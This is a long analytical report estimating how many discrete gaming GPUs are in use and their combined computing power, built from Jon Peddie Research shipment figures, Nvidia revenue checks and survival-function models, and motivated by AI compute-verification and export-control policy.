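# Estimating how many gaming GPUs are in use and how much computing power they hold

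## What is being counted

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw three-dimensional games, and mass production for that market made them cheap. *The Many Roles and Names of the GPU* (Peddie, 2018) describes how they then spread into film rendering, supercomputers and machine learning. A gaming card can do the same kinds of work, within the limits of its speed and memory.

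Manufacturers have sold hundreds of millions of gaming GPUs, but nobody keeps a register of the ones still running, so their number and total computing power can only be estimated. Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point that a chip can perform each second. A recent mid-priced gaming card peaks at well over ten trillion FLOP/s.

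The people interested in these figures are mostly those who work on rules for AI and want to know how much of the world's computing power lies outside the datacenters that regulators can see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what an inspector would have to check under a treaty, including that no party holds a large, decentralized collection of AI chips. Whether gaming PCs could supply such a collection depends partly on how many of them exist. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end AI chips, since a much lower one would intrude on consumer hardware. They also count scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them, so the world's gaming PCs do not form a cluster, however large their combined capacity.

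Datacenter chips are better documented than gaming GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper excludes consumer GPUs from its analysis and leaves to further research whether they could be used to break an agreement.

Other proposals make assumptions about the number of gaming cards without counting them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any cluster with more capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of datacenter chip. The draft equates 16 H100s with 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, so a single gaming PC falls far below the threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on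 building treaty enforcement into chips, concludes that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs altogether. One of its reasons, which depends on the count being low enough, is that too few exist for anyone to stockpile a dangerous quantity unnoticed. Another, which depends on the count being high, is that nobody could practically recall the cards already in people's homes.

Export-control officials have a similar interest. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank report that predates GPT-5, estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. That would be enough for significant AI capabilities, but not to keep up with the frontier. A million cards would make an enormous cluster, though they are only a small share of the world's stock. However, a stockpiler would want only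 the fastest models, which are far fewer.

### Chips, boards and laptops

A discrete GPU is a separate chip with its own fast memory. An integrated GPU is part of the computer's main processor, has fewer arithmetic units, and shares memory with the rest of the machine. In a desktop PC, the discrete GPU usually comes on an add-in board, the graphics card that plugs into a slot. In a laptop, the manufacturer normally mounts it on the main circuit board, so figures for add-in boards exclude it.

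One computer can hold more than one kind of GPU. In *GPU's names*, Peddie gives the example of a desktop with a graphics card, an integrated GPU in its processor, and a third GPU in an external box. Most gaming PCs have at least the first two. Counting GPUs is therefore different from counting computers or people who play games.

"Gaming GPU" here means a discrete GPU from a consumer product line, in a desktop or a laptop, regardless of how its owner uses it.

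### One household, three counts

Suppose a household has bought three graphics cards over ten years. The newest is in the main PC. The one before it is in a second PC, where a child plays older games. The first card burned out and is in a drawer.

Counting shipments gives three cards, because each left a factory once. Counting the cards the household owns also gives three. Counting the installed base, meaning the units in use at a given date, gives two. Counting the cards active at a given moment usually gives zero, because nobody in the house is playing a game for most of the day.

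The gaps between the three counts change when they are measured in computing power instead of cards. Suppose the new card peaks at 30 trillion FLOP/s, the older one at 6 trillion, and the dead one, when it worked, at 3 trillion. The household has then bought 39 trillion FLOP/s over the years and has 36 trillion installed. Leaving out the dead card cuts the number of cards by a third but the capacity by only 8 percent, because people tend to retire old, slow cards. An error about lifetimes therefore distorts an estimate of the number of cards more than an estimate of their capacity, as long as new cards keep getting faster.

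Idle time makes a far larger difference. If the new card runs at full speed for three hours a day and the older one for one hour, the household's average over 24 hours is 4 trillion FLOP/s, a ninth of its installed capacity. These estimates usually count installed capacity, the most the machines could do if they all ran at once, because an idle card can start work at any time.

Shipment figures also need care because they record deliveries from makers to distributors and PC builders, and a delivered card may wait months for a buyer. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Jon Peddie Research* carries Peddie's account of 2018, when sellers had ordered more boards than customers wanted and the surplus depressed later shipments. Something similar happened in 2026. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that PC manufacturers rebuilt their stocks in the second quarter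 and then had reason to hold back, while some gamers had already bought early to avoid price rises. These delays mostly cancel in a sum over ten years, but they matter for the last few quarters, where a card that has shipped may still be in a warehouse.

A sharp fall in shipments also doesn't mean a similar fall in the number of cards in use. Makers shipped 13 million discrete GPUs in the last quarter of 2022, half the 26 million shipped a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Intel Arc Closes Gap With AMD’s Radeon GPU Share*. The installed base cannot have halved, since most of the cards bought in earlier years were still in their PCs. The two quantities also differ in size. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, forecasts an installed base of 193 million add-in boards in 2030, which is more than four years of shipments at the 2025 rate.

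### What the scope leaves out

The "GPU shipments" reported in headlines often include much more than gaming cards. Jon Peddie Research, the main public source for these numbers, put worldwide PC GPU shipments at 72.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers desktops, laptops and workstations, and equals 118 GPUs for every 100 PC processors (Peddie, 2026, *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*). The ratio can exceed 100 because many machines have both an integrated and a discrete GPU. The total excludes 3.75 million datacenter GPUs, which the firm counted separately.

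Most of the 72.8 million GPUs were integrated. Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*, puts integrated GPUs at 54.9 million for the same quarter, which leaves about 17.9 million discrete ones. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that 11.2 million of those were desktop boards. The remaining 6.7 million or so were mostly in laptops.

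| What the count includes | Units shipped, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Desktop add-in boards only | 11.2 million |
| All discrete PC GPUs, laptops included | about 17.9 million |
| All PC GPUs, integrated ones included | 72.8 million |

Using the last row as a count of graphics cards would overstate the number by a factor of 6.5, or by a factor of four if discrete laptop GPUs are included. Using only the first row would miss more than a third of discrete GPUs.

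The middle row is the least certain of the three because it is calculated by subtracting one estimate from another. To check this method against the previous quarter, *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (Peddie, 2026) gives a total of 75.5 million, of which 56.6 million were integrated, leaving 18.9 million. *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (Tom's Hardware) instead used the ratio of GPUs to processors and Nvidia's market share, and reached about 20 million for the same quarter. An uncertainty of about a million per quarter seems reasonable.

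The count excludes integrated GPUs because they are weak and because nearly every PC has one, whether or not anybody plays games on it. Including them would roughly quadruple the number of units but raise total computing power much less. If an integrated GPU had a twentieth of the computing power of an average discrete one, adding three of them for every discrete GPU would raise the total by about 15 percent.

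Consoles are a harder case, since a modern console contains a GPU comparable to a mid-range card. Sony alone had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 machines by the end of 2025, which is over a year's worth of discrete PC GPUs at the late-2026 rate. The argument for leaving consoles out is that their makers lock them down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that it is difficult to run arbitrary software on them, and suggests similar limits as a model for consumer AI chips. Consoles therefore belong in a count of all the computing hardware people have at home, but mostly not in a count of hardware that could be used for AI work. The two counts are easy to mix up. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*, for example, relays a claim by Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, that Fortnite players'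 gaming PCs and consoles together amount to up to 30 gigawatts. Gigawatts also measure electrical power, so converting them into FLOP/s requires knowing how efficient each machine is.

Workstation cards, by contrast, are included in the shipment figures but fall outside the scope of this estimate. They are discrete GPUs that engineers, film studios and laboratories buy for professional work. They often use the same chips as gaming cards, but they are left out because they are business equipment from separate product lines. Removing them from the 17.9 million requires a number that Peddie's headline totals do not give. Computer Graphics World's *Graphics Add-In Board Market Shows Double-Digit Growth Year to Year*, which covers the 2021 market, also lists servers, rendering farms, cryptocurrency mining farms and scientific instruments among the uses of add-in boards. A count based on shipments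 therefore somewhat overstates the number of gaming cards, even before any of them wear out.

Including devices other than PCs and consoles can change the answer greatly. In *How are compute assets distributed in the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant estimated that low-power chips embedded in other devices held 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and inferred that this was more than all GPUs held. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated the combined capacity of GPUs and TPUs, Google's own AI chips, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about three times the figure for embedded chips. Both estimates are rough, and the consumer share of world computing power could be high or low depending on whether phones, cars and appliances count as consumer hardware.

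### The calculation in one line

With the scope fixed, the whole estimate is one sum:

capacity in use = units sold × fraction surviving × capacity per unit, summed over all models and years of sale

In symbols, the capacity at date *t* is

C(t) = Σₘ Σᵧ N(m, y) × S(t − y) × c(m)

where N(m, y) is the number of units of model *m* sold in year *y*, S is the survival function (the fraction of units still in use after a given number of years), and c(m) is the capacity of one unit in FLOP/s. Dropping the last factor gives the number of GPUs in use instead of their computing power.

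Suppose a maker sells one million units of a card in 2022 and two million in 2024, each with a capacity of 10 trillion FLOP/s. If 90 percent of cards are still in use after two years and 70 percent after four, then 0.7 million cards from 2022 and 1.8 million from 2024 are still in use in 2026. Multiplying the total of 2.5 million cards by 10 trillion FLOP/s gives a combined capacity of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

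The formula applies one survival function to every model, although a fast card may well stay in use longer than a slow one. It also uses each card's peak capacity, which real programs seldom reach. Because the factors multiply, errors in the same direction compound. If sales, survival and capacity per unit are each 20 percent too high, the total is 73 percent too high.

There are two ways to estimate the number of GPUs in use. The first, used in the formula, starts with the number of units makers shipped each year and subtracts those that owners have probably retired, so the estimate will be wrong if the assumed lifetimes are wrong. AI Impacts used a version of this method, dividing the money buyers spent on GPUs by the price per unit of performance. The second method starts with a sample of machines in use. The best-known sample is the Steam Hardware Survey, in which the game distributor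 Valve asks some users of its Steam store each month for permission to record what is in their computers. Because such a survey covers machines still in use, it requires no assumption about how long cards last. But it gives only percentages, and converting them to numbers of cards requires a separate figure for how many gaming PCs there are. The estimate will also be wrong if the PCs in the sample differ from the rest.

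## Counting the cards sold

The first factor in the formula is the number of units sold. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design nearly all PC graphics chips, but they seldom publish unit sales alongside their revenue, so the public numbers come from market analysts. Jon Peddie Research (JPR) and Mercury Research have followed this market for decades. Most news articles repeat JPR's figures, and those that seem to give a separate count have usually taken it from a JPR release.

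### How analysts build the figures

JPR does not publish its method in full. In a statement in Computer Graphics World's *GPU Industry Starts to Gear Up for Q3 after Moderate Q1 Sales*, the firm describes its work as data collection and modeling, with some assumptions. Peddie gave more detail in early 2023, when his firm's numbers appeared to show Intel level with AMD in discrete GPUs. According to HotHardware, he said the Intel number was an estimate based on Intel's financial report, and called it "soft data" because it depended on average selling prices. Estimating units this way means dividing revenue by an assumed price, so an error in the price causes an error in the unit count.

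JPR issues two quarterly reports. *Market Watch* covers all PC GPUs, including integrated ones, and the *Add-in Board Report* covers desktop cards. JPR publishes a short, free press release for each, with the quarter's total, some percentage changes and a chart of market shares. The full reports cost $3,000 an issue or $6,000 a year. Buyers of *Market Watch* also get a workbook with the data behind the charts, which JPR says now includes server GPUs back to early 2021. The *Add-in Board Report* adds each company's share of units, the installed base and the proportion of desktop PCs that have a card.

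Journalists calculate the figures missing from JPR's press releases. AnandTech, which did this for years, explained that the releases do not give unit sales for each company, so it multiplied the total by each company's market share. When a release also omitted the total, AnandTech calculated it from older published numbers. It also warned that chip companies sometimes restate their past shipments. JPR uses the new numbers in later reports but leaves the old press releases online unchanged, so two articles can give different figures for the same quarter even if neither contains a mistake.

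Mercury Research sells its counts to subscribers and publishes too few of them to build a separate yearly series. The German hardware site 3DCenter used data from Mercury and JPR to compile a history of market shares covering nearly 14 years. TechPowerUp noted that the result differed slightly from JPR's numbers and that Mercury's seemed more conservative. The small difference is mildly reassuring, but both firms presumably rely on data from the same few chip companies, so both could be wrong in the same way.

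### Desktop cards since 2016

No free source gives the whole series, but JPR's releases and the articles based on them contain enough to assemble one.

| Year | Desktop cards shipped (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 48 | three quarters' estimates plus a growth rate |
| 2017 | 52 | JPR total |
| 2018 | about 48 | one JPR quarter, the rest from growth rates |
| 2019 | 38 to 40 | upper and lower limits |
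| 2020 | 42 | JPR total |
| 2021 | 49 to 50 | two slightly different totals |
| 2022 | 37.9 | total from JPR data |
| 2023 | about 30 | three quarters from JPR data, one assumed |
| 2024 | 34.7 | total from JPR data |
| 2025 | 44.8 | JPR total |
| 2026, first three quarters | 35.5 | 11.8, 12.5 and 11.2 |

The rows add up to about 460 million cards over ten and three-quarter years. This total is more reliable than some of the rows, because a card that JPR assigned to the wrong quarter or year is still counted once in the total.

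Shilov (2016), in *Discrete Desktop GPU Market Trends Q3 2016*, reports that 34.4 million cards shipped in the first three quarters of 2016, including 13.04 million in the third. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Gains 2% Discrete GPU Market Share in Q1 2017*, reports that shipments rose 5.6 percent in the fourth quarter, which implies 13.8 million cards for that quarter and 48.2 million for the year. A JPR release published by TechPowerUp in 2018 gives 52 million for 2017.

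The 2018 figure is the weakest. Jon Peddie Research (JPR) counted 8.8 million cards in the fourth quarter. A later JPR release, also on TechPowerUp, reports 10.5 million for the third quarter of 2019, up 6.2 percent on the year, so the third quarter of 2018 must have been about 9.9 million. Notebookcheck reports that this was 19.2 percent below the second quarter, and JPR reported that the second quarter was 28 percent below the first. That gives 12.2 million for the second quarter, 17 million for the first, and about 48 million for the year.

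Working forward from 2016 gives a higher estimate. AnandTech reported that desktop GPUs rose 9.7 percent over the year to the fourth quarter of 2017 but fell 4.6 percent from the third quarter, which puts the third quarter of 2017 at about 15.8 million. Notebookcheck reported a 16 percent fall from then to the third quarter of 2018, which would leave 13.3 million, a third more than the 9.9 million above. The lower number fits better with the 8.8 million that followed, but the gap shows how quickly a chain of percentages can drift from the true count.

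Only a range can be worked out for 2019. 3DTested's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that 2022 sales were the lowest on record at 37.86 million cards, so the 2019 total must have been higher. It also reports that AMD sold around 10 million cards in 2019 and that Nvidia sold fewer that year than the 30.34 million it sold in 2022, so the 2019 total cannot have been much above 40 million.

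*Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021*, published in JPR's own GraphicSpeak, gives 42 million cards for 2020 and "over 50 million" for 2021, while the Tom's Hardware article gives 49.15 million for 2021. The 2023 total can be estimated from partial figures. TechPowerUp reports that makers shipped 18.2 million cards in the first half of 2024, 46 percent more than a year earlier, so they shipped about 12.5 million in the first half of 2023. They shipped another 8.9 million in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter was close to the quarters on either side of it, the total for 2023 was about 30 million, which would mean the record low of 2022 lasted only a year.

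Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* gives 34.7 million cards for 2024 and 44.28 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is half a million below the 44.8 million in Peddie's release of November 2026, probably mostly because JPR revised its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025. JPR first put that quarter at 11.5 million. KitGuru's *Jon Peddie Research report highlights sluggish Q1 for PC market* then reported 11.8 million for the first quarter of 2026, a fall of 0.6 percent, so JPR must have raised its fourth-quarter figure to nearly 11.9 million.

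Shipments reached 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022 (Shilov, 2026, *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*). They fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, when they normally rise. Peddie attributes the fall mainly to AI datacenters, which had absorbed so much of the memory supply that cards and PCs became too expensive for many buyers. He also cites the early buying and PC makers' caution already described, weak demand from people who build their own desktops, a tighter supply of GPUs and a lack of new models. DrUsmanSaleem (2026), in *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*, puts more weight on a shortage of Nvidia cards, since AMD gained share that quarter.

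JPR does not say how much each cause contributed. Shipments of desktop processors rose from 14 million to 17.4 million in the same quarter, so a general slump in desktop PCs was not one of the causes. The attach rate, which is cards shipped divided by desktop processors shipped, fell from 89 to 64 percent.

JPR expects the decline to continue, to 33.6 million cards in 2028, but its forecasts have a poor record. Early in 2026 Peddie predicted a fall of almost 10 percent for the year, to about 40 million. Since 35.5 million had already shipped by September, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be under 5 million. An older forecast of the market's value was further off. *Graphics Card Shipments Have Jumped 32% in 2022*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that JPR expected annual card sales of $57 billion by 2025, but sales in the third quarter of 2025 were $8.8 billion, or about $35 billion at an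 annual rate.

### Adding laptops

JPR's free releases have no regular series for discrete laptop GPUs. The subtraction used earlier for the third quarter of 2026 works only for quarters with a published or estimated total for discrete GPUs.

For the fourth quarter of 2022, HotHardware reported 13 million discrete GPUs across desktops, laptops and embedded PCs. Of these, 7.3 million were desktop cards, which leaves 5.7 million for laptops and embedded PCs. But the 13 million was too high. Jon Peddie Research explained in *Adjustment to Q422 JPR dGPU Market Report* that it had counted Intel's Ponte Vecchio boards, which went into the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, as PC graphics. The correction reduced the total for all PC GPUs from the 64.2 million in Display Daily's *PC Graphics Shipments Decreased 38% in 2022* to 63.7 million.

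Half a million units is less than 1 percent of all PC GPUs, but about 4 percent of the discrete ones and over 40 percent of the 1.2 million that JPR had credited to Intel. It is also far more than the roughly 64,000 chips in Aurora. Peddie's remark about selling prices suggests that JPR may have divided Intel's revenue by the price of an ordinary graphics card, which would have counted each supercomputer chip, priced at thousands of dollars, as many cards. With the correction, discrete shipments in that quarter were about 12.5 million and laptop GPUs a little over 5 million.

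There are two ways to estimate discrete laptop GPU sales for the second quarter of 2026. The first is to subtract the 12.5 million desktop cards from the 18.9 million discrete GPUs implied by JPR's totals, which leaves 6.4 million. The second is to start with Nvidia's sales, since Nvidia sells few integrated GPUs for PCs. TechSpot puts Nvidia's share at 23 percent of the quarter's 75.5 million GPUs, or 17.4 million. Shilov puts its share of desktop cards at 90 percent, or 11.3 million. The difference is 6.1 million Nvidia laptop GPUs, and AMD and Intel would add some more. The two methods agree well, and they suggest that Tom's Hardware's estimate of about 20 million discrete GPUs is slightly high.

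Another number for that quarter, 13.24 million, remains in the web address of the Tom's Hardware article but not in the text. It looks like an early estimate of desktop cards that JPR's own count of 12.5 million replaced within days. The estimate was probably made by raising the first quarter's 11.8 million desktop cards by 12.2 percent, which was JPR's growth rate for all discrete GPUs, including those in laptops. The number cannot be the total for desktops and laptops together, because Nvidia alone shipped more than that.

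| Quarter | Desktop cards (millions) | Laptop GPUs (millions) | Laptop GPUs per desktop card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2016 | 13.0 | about 10 | 0.8 |
| Q4 2021 | 13.2 | about 13 | 1.0 |
| Q3 2022 | 6.9 | about 7 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2022 | 7.3 | about 5 | 0.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 12.0 | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

The figure for 2016 is Shilov's rough estimate. He multiplied the number of PCs sold by the 35 percent that JPR believed had a discrete GPU, got about 24 million, and allowed roughly 10 million for laptops. The figure for the third quarter of 2022 comes from a Tom's Hardware report quoted in APH Networks' *Desktop GPU Sales Hit 20-Year Low*. Peddie reports that discrete shipments fell 11 percent in the year after the third quarter of 2025, which puts them at about 20 million in that quarter.

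The ratio in the last column averages about 0.75 laptop GPUs per desktop card. At that ratio, the 460 million desktop cards shipped since 2016 imply about 345 million laptop GPUs, for a total of roughly 800 million. The average is uncertain because it uses only seven of the 43 quarters, none of them between 2017 and 2020. If the true average were 0.6, the total would be about 740 million, and if it were 1.0, about 920 million. This uncertainty about laptops is larger than all the discrepancies in the desktop series combined.

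### Errors in the published numbers

JPR published two different figures for the fall in desktop cards in the same quarter, 4 percent on November 23, 2026, and 9.9 percent on November 30. The unit counts confirm the later figure, since they fell from 12.5 million in the second quarter to 11.2 million in the next, or about 10 percent. For a 4 percent fall, the second-quarter count would have had to be only 11.7 million.

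The second-quarter release had a similar problem. Peddie reported a rise of 10 percent, but Shilov calculated 5.9 percent from the published units. For all PC GPUs, Peddie gave 70.3 million in the first quarter and 75.5 million in the second, a rise of 7.4 percent, but the second release listed 10.4 percent. Restatements may account for some of these differences, but unit counts are still safer to use than growth rates, and a series built mostly from growth rates, like the one for 2018, is the least reliable.

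Some errors are plain misprints. Peddie's release for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives the market as 756 million GPUs when it must have been 75.6 million, and KitGuru's *Market research shows GPU market shrank in Q4 2025* repeated the larger number. Digital Trends' *GPU shipments increased by 25% in 2021, raising questions about shortage* reported that makers shipped 12.7 million cards in 2021, which is about right for one quarter of that year. Errors by a factor of four or ten are easy to catch by comparing the figure with a neighboring quarter's.

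The attach rates are more confusing because they are about 100 points too high, as if JPR had added one integrated GPU for each processor. For the third quarter of 2024, I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives a rate of 141 percent, but 8.1 million cards divided by 20.1 million processors is 40 percent. A year later, Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025) gives 162 percent, but the same division gives 63 percent. Multiplying processors by the published rate would give about 28 million cards for the 2024 quarter instead of 8 million.

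Even JPR's historical totals vary between releases. Its 2018 release gave 2,070 million boards shipped since 1981, but its release for the third quarter of 2019 gave 1,299 million. Some releases give the peak year as 1998, with 116 million boards, and others as 1999, with 114 million. Boards that old hardly matter to a count of cards in use today, but the 771 million discrepancy is a reason not to start from a cumulative total.

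Stockpiling can make even a correct count of deliveries misleading. After sellers ordered too many cards in early 2018, quarterly shipments fell by about half between the first and last quarters of that year. Peddie (2025) reported in *Q2'25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter* that shipments jumped 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and he later attributed the increase to panic buying ahead of tariffs.

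It is less clear how many of the 12.5 million cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 went into PC makers' stocks. Shilov inferred from the high attach rate that most went to gamers buying in shops. Even if a fifth of the 12.5 million were still unsold at the end of the year, those 2.5 million cards would be about half a percent of the desktop cards shipped since 2016.

### JPR's forecast of the installed base

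JPR also estimates the number of desktop cards in use, but the rest of the calculation is still needed. JPR's free releases have given only a forecast for some years ahead, and that forecast has changed a great deal.

| Release covering | Forecast installed base (millions) | At the end of | Yearly shipments implied for that year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 119 | 2028 | 27 |
| Q2 2025 | 163 | 2028 | 28 |
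| Q3 2025 | 152 | 2029 | 34 |
| Q4 2025 | 172 | 2028 or 2029 | 26 to 27 |
| Q2 2026 | 193 | 2030 | 39 |
| Q3 2026 | not in the free release | – | 34 (for 2028) |

The last column applies the growth rate in each release to the yearly totals above. Peddie's *Q4'25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives the end date for its growth rate as 2029 in the headline and 2028 in the text, so that date is uncertain.

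The forecast rose by 74 million cards, or 62 percent, between December 2024 and September 2026. The December 2024 forecast implied about 63 million cards for 2025 and 2026 together, but the actual number will be around 91 million, which explains 28 million of the increase. The later end date does not explain the rest, because a longer forecast adds new cards but also gives old ones more time to wear out.

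The forecasts of shipments and of the installed base also move in opposite directions. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, JPR became more optimistic about future shipments but cut its forecast of the installed base from 163 to 152 million. A quarter later it became more pessimistic about shipments but raised the base to 172 million. The forecast base equals anywhere from 4.4 to more than 6 years of shipments. JPR may have changed its assumptions about how long cards last, or changed what it counts, but it doesn't explain the changes in its free releases. The original 119 million happens to equal the shipments that the same forecast implied for 2025 through 2028, as if every card lasted exactly four years. None of the later figures equals four years of shipments.

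JPR's forecasts for discrete GPUs in general are no steadier. In its release for the fourth quarter of 2025, JPR expected 25 percent of PCs to have a discrete GPU within five years, but in the next quarter's release it expected only 12 percent.

JPR's November 2026 release leaves out the installed base and lists it among the contents of the $3,000 report. The release forecasts shipments of 33.6 million in 2028, about 8 million below what JPR's September forecast implied, so the installed-base figure of 193 million is probably out of date too. Readers without the paid report do better to start from JPR's shipment figures, which it has revised by a few percent, than from its installed-base figure, which it has revised by more than half.

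### A check from revenue

Nvidia's accounts offer a partly independent test of GPU sales estimates, because the company reports its revenue to investors under legal obligations that do not apply to analysts' estimates. The test is to divide Nvidia's gaming revenue by the number of GPUs it seems to have sold and see whether the resulting average price is believable.

Nvidia's gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. JPR counted 12.0 million desktop cards in the nearest calendar quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Latest GPU market analysis shows Nvidia losing ground to AMD* puts Nvidia's share at 92 percent. That works out to about 11 million Nvidia cards and $389 of gaming revenue per card.

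This figure is too high because the revenue also covers laptop GPUs. If Nvidia supplied 90 percent of the roughly 8 million laptop GPUs shipped that quarter, it sold about 18.3 million GPUs in all, or $235 of revenue per GPU. The revenue also includes console chips, which lowers the figure further. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Gaming revenue hits a record $3.8 billion* notes that Nvidia listed the Nintendo Switch 2's processor among its gaming highlights earlier that year, and Wccftech describes the old gaming segment as GeForce GPUs plus console chips. Nvidia does not publish the share of revenue from console chips, but if it was 10 percent, the revenue per PC GPU was about $211.

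For comparison, JPR valued that quarter's desktop cards at $8.8 billion, an average of $732 each. Nvidia mostly sells chips to other companies, which add a circuit board, a cooler and their own profit, so it should receive well under the price of a card. Laptop GPUs probably lower Nvidia's average revenue per GPU further, and JPR's average is raised by expensive workstation cards, which don't count toward Nvidia's gaming revenue. An average of $210 to $235 per GPU for Nvidia is therefore believable, if rather low.

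The check is better at ruling out an undercount than an overcount. If Nvidia had sold twice as many GPUs as JPR counted, it would have received less than $120 for each, about a sixth of the price of an average card, which is hard to believe. If it had sold half as many, it would have received around $420 to $470 for each, which is high but not absurd. The check would not reveal an error of 10 or 20 percent in JPR's count, particularly since Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month after the calendar quarter.

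The price also has to come from the same period as the revenue. The average graphics card cost $1,056 in 2021 and $637 in 2022, after the cryptocurrency boom, according to the Tom's Hardware article on 2022. Dividing the 2022 market of $24.1 billion by the 2021 price would give 23 million cards instead of the 38 million in JPR's data.

The check has been much weaker since the quarter ending on April 26, 2026, because Nvidia no longer reports gaming revenue separately. It now reports a segment called Edge Computing, which it defines as including PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations, robots and cars. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters reported under both systems. In each one, Edge Computing revenue equaled the sum of four former segments: gaming, professional visualization, automotive and a small remainder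 for PC makers and others.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment* puts first-quarter revenue from Edge Computing at $6.4 billion, out of a total of $81.6 billion. KitGuru's market shares imply that Nvidia accounted for 91 percent of that quarter's 11.8 million desktop cards, or 10.7 million. Dividing Edge Computing revenue by Nvidia's desktop cards gives almost $600 per card, compared with $389 in the earlier calculation, but much of the increase comes from workstations and cars.

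An analyst can estimate gaming's share of Edge Computing revenue from the last quarter with separate figures, which ended in January 2026. For that quarter, Tom's Hardware reports $3.73 billion for gaming, $1.32 billion for professional graphics and $0.16 billion for PC makers. Gaming was 72 percent of those three combined, and less once automotive is added. If gaming still made up between 60 and 70 percent of Edge Computing a quarter later, it brought in between $3.8 and $4.5 billion. But professional graphics had grown by 74 percent in one quarter, so the old proportions will soon be of little use.

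### What Nvidia has said about its installed base

Nvidia must know more than any analyst about how many of its GPUs are in use, but it has published only a round number. In a company profile, Nvidia (2025) states that more than 200 million gamers and creators use GeForce, its consumer line of GPUs. At Nvidia's March 2026 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang said the installed base of all GPUs that run the company's CUDA software, including datacenter chips, was "so large" that a software improvement benefits millions of users, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

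The 200 million counts people, who may own two GeForce machines or share one, and the profile does not explain how Nvidia arrived at it. It includes laptop users, so it is not comparable with JPR's 193 million desktop boards. It looks like a low minimum for the number of GPUs in use. Nvidia sold about 18 million discrete PC GPUs in a typical quarter of 2025 and 2026, and at that rate it would sell 200 million in less than three years. If most owners keep a GPU for longer than that, the number in use is likely to be higher.

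## Allowing for cards that have been retired

Makers have shipped roughly 800 million discrete GPUs since the start of 2016, but owners have stopped using many of them. Leaving capacity out of the earlier formula gives the installed base at date *t*:

B(t) = Σᵧ N(y) × S(t − y)

where N(y) is the number of cards sold in year *y* and the survival function S(a) is the fraction still in use after *a* years.

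When yearly sales are steady, the installed base equals yearly sales times the mean lifetime, just as a school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each of them for six years has 600 pupils. Dividing the installed base by yearly sales therefore gives the mean lifetime. JPR's forecasts of the desktop cards in use equaled between 4.4 and a little over 6 years of shipments, so the firm seems to assume a mean lifetime in that range.

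Statisticians use the same approach to estimate how much electronic waste a country produces. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Electronic Products Generation and Recycling Methodology Review* (2016) describes how the agency applies assumed lifespans to past yearly sales of desktops, laptops and other electronics. *E-waste Statistics* (Forti, Baldé and Kuehr, 2018) sets out an international version, and the European Union has adopted its main ideas. Waste statisticians use the survival function to estimate how many products go out of use each year, whereas counting GPUs requires using it to estimate how many remain in use.

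### The shape of the curve

Two groups of cards can have the same mean lifetime even if one is retired all at once and the other gradually. The simplest survival function is a fixed cut-off, which treats every card as in use until a certain age and none after it. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, an old page now marked as out of date, assumed that hardware lasts about three years and so multiplied one year's purchases by three. This method is easy to calculate, but the count can drop suddenly when cards from a boom year reach the cut-off. With a six-year limit, all of the roughly 50 million desktop cards shipped in 2021 would disappear from the count during 2027.

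A normal distribution spreads retirements in a bell curve around the mean lifetime, μ. The survival function, which is the fraction of cards still in use at age a, is S(a) = 1 − Φ((a − μ)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Some cards are retired early and some late, but very few last much longer than the mean.

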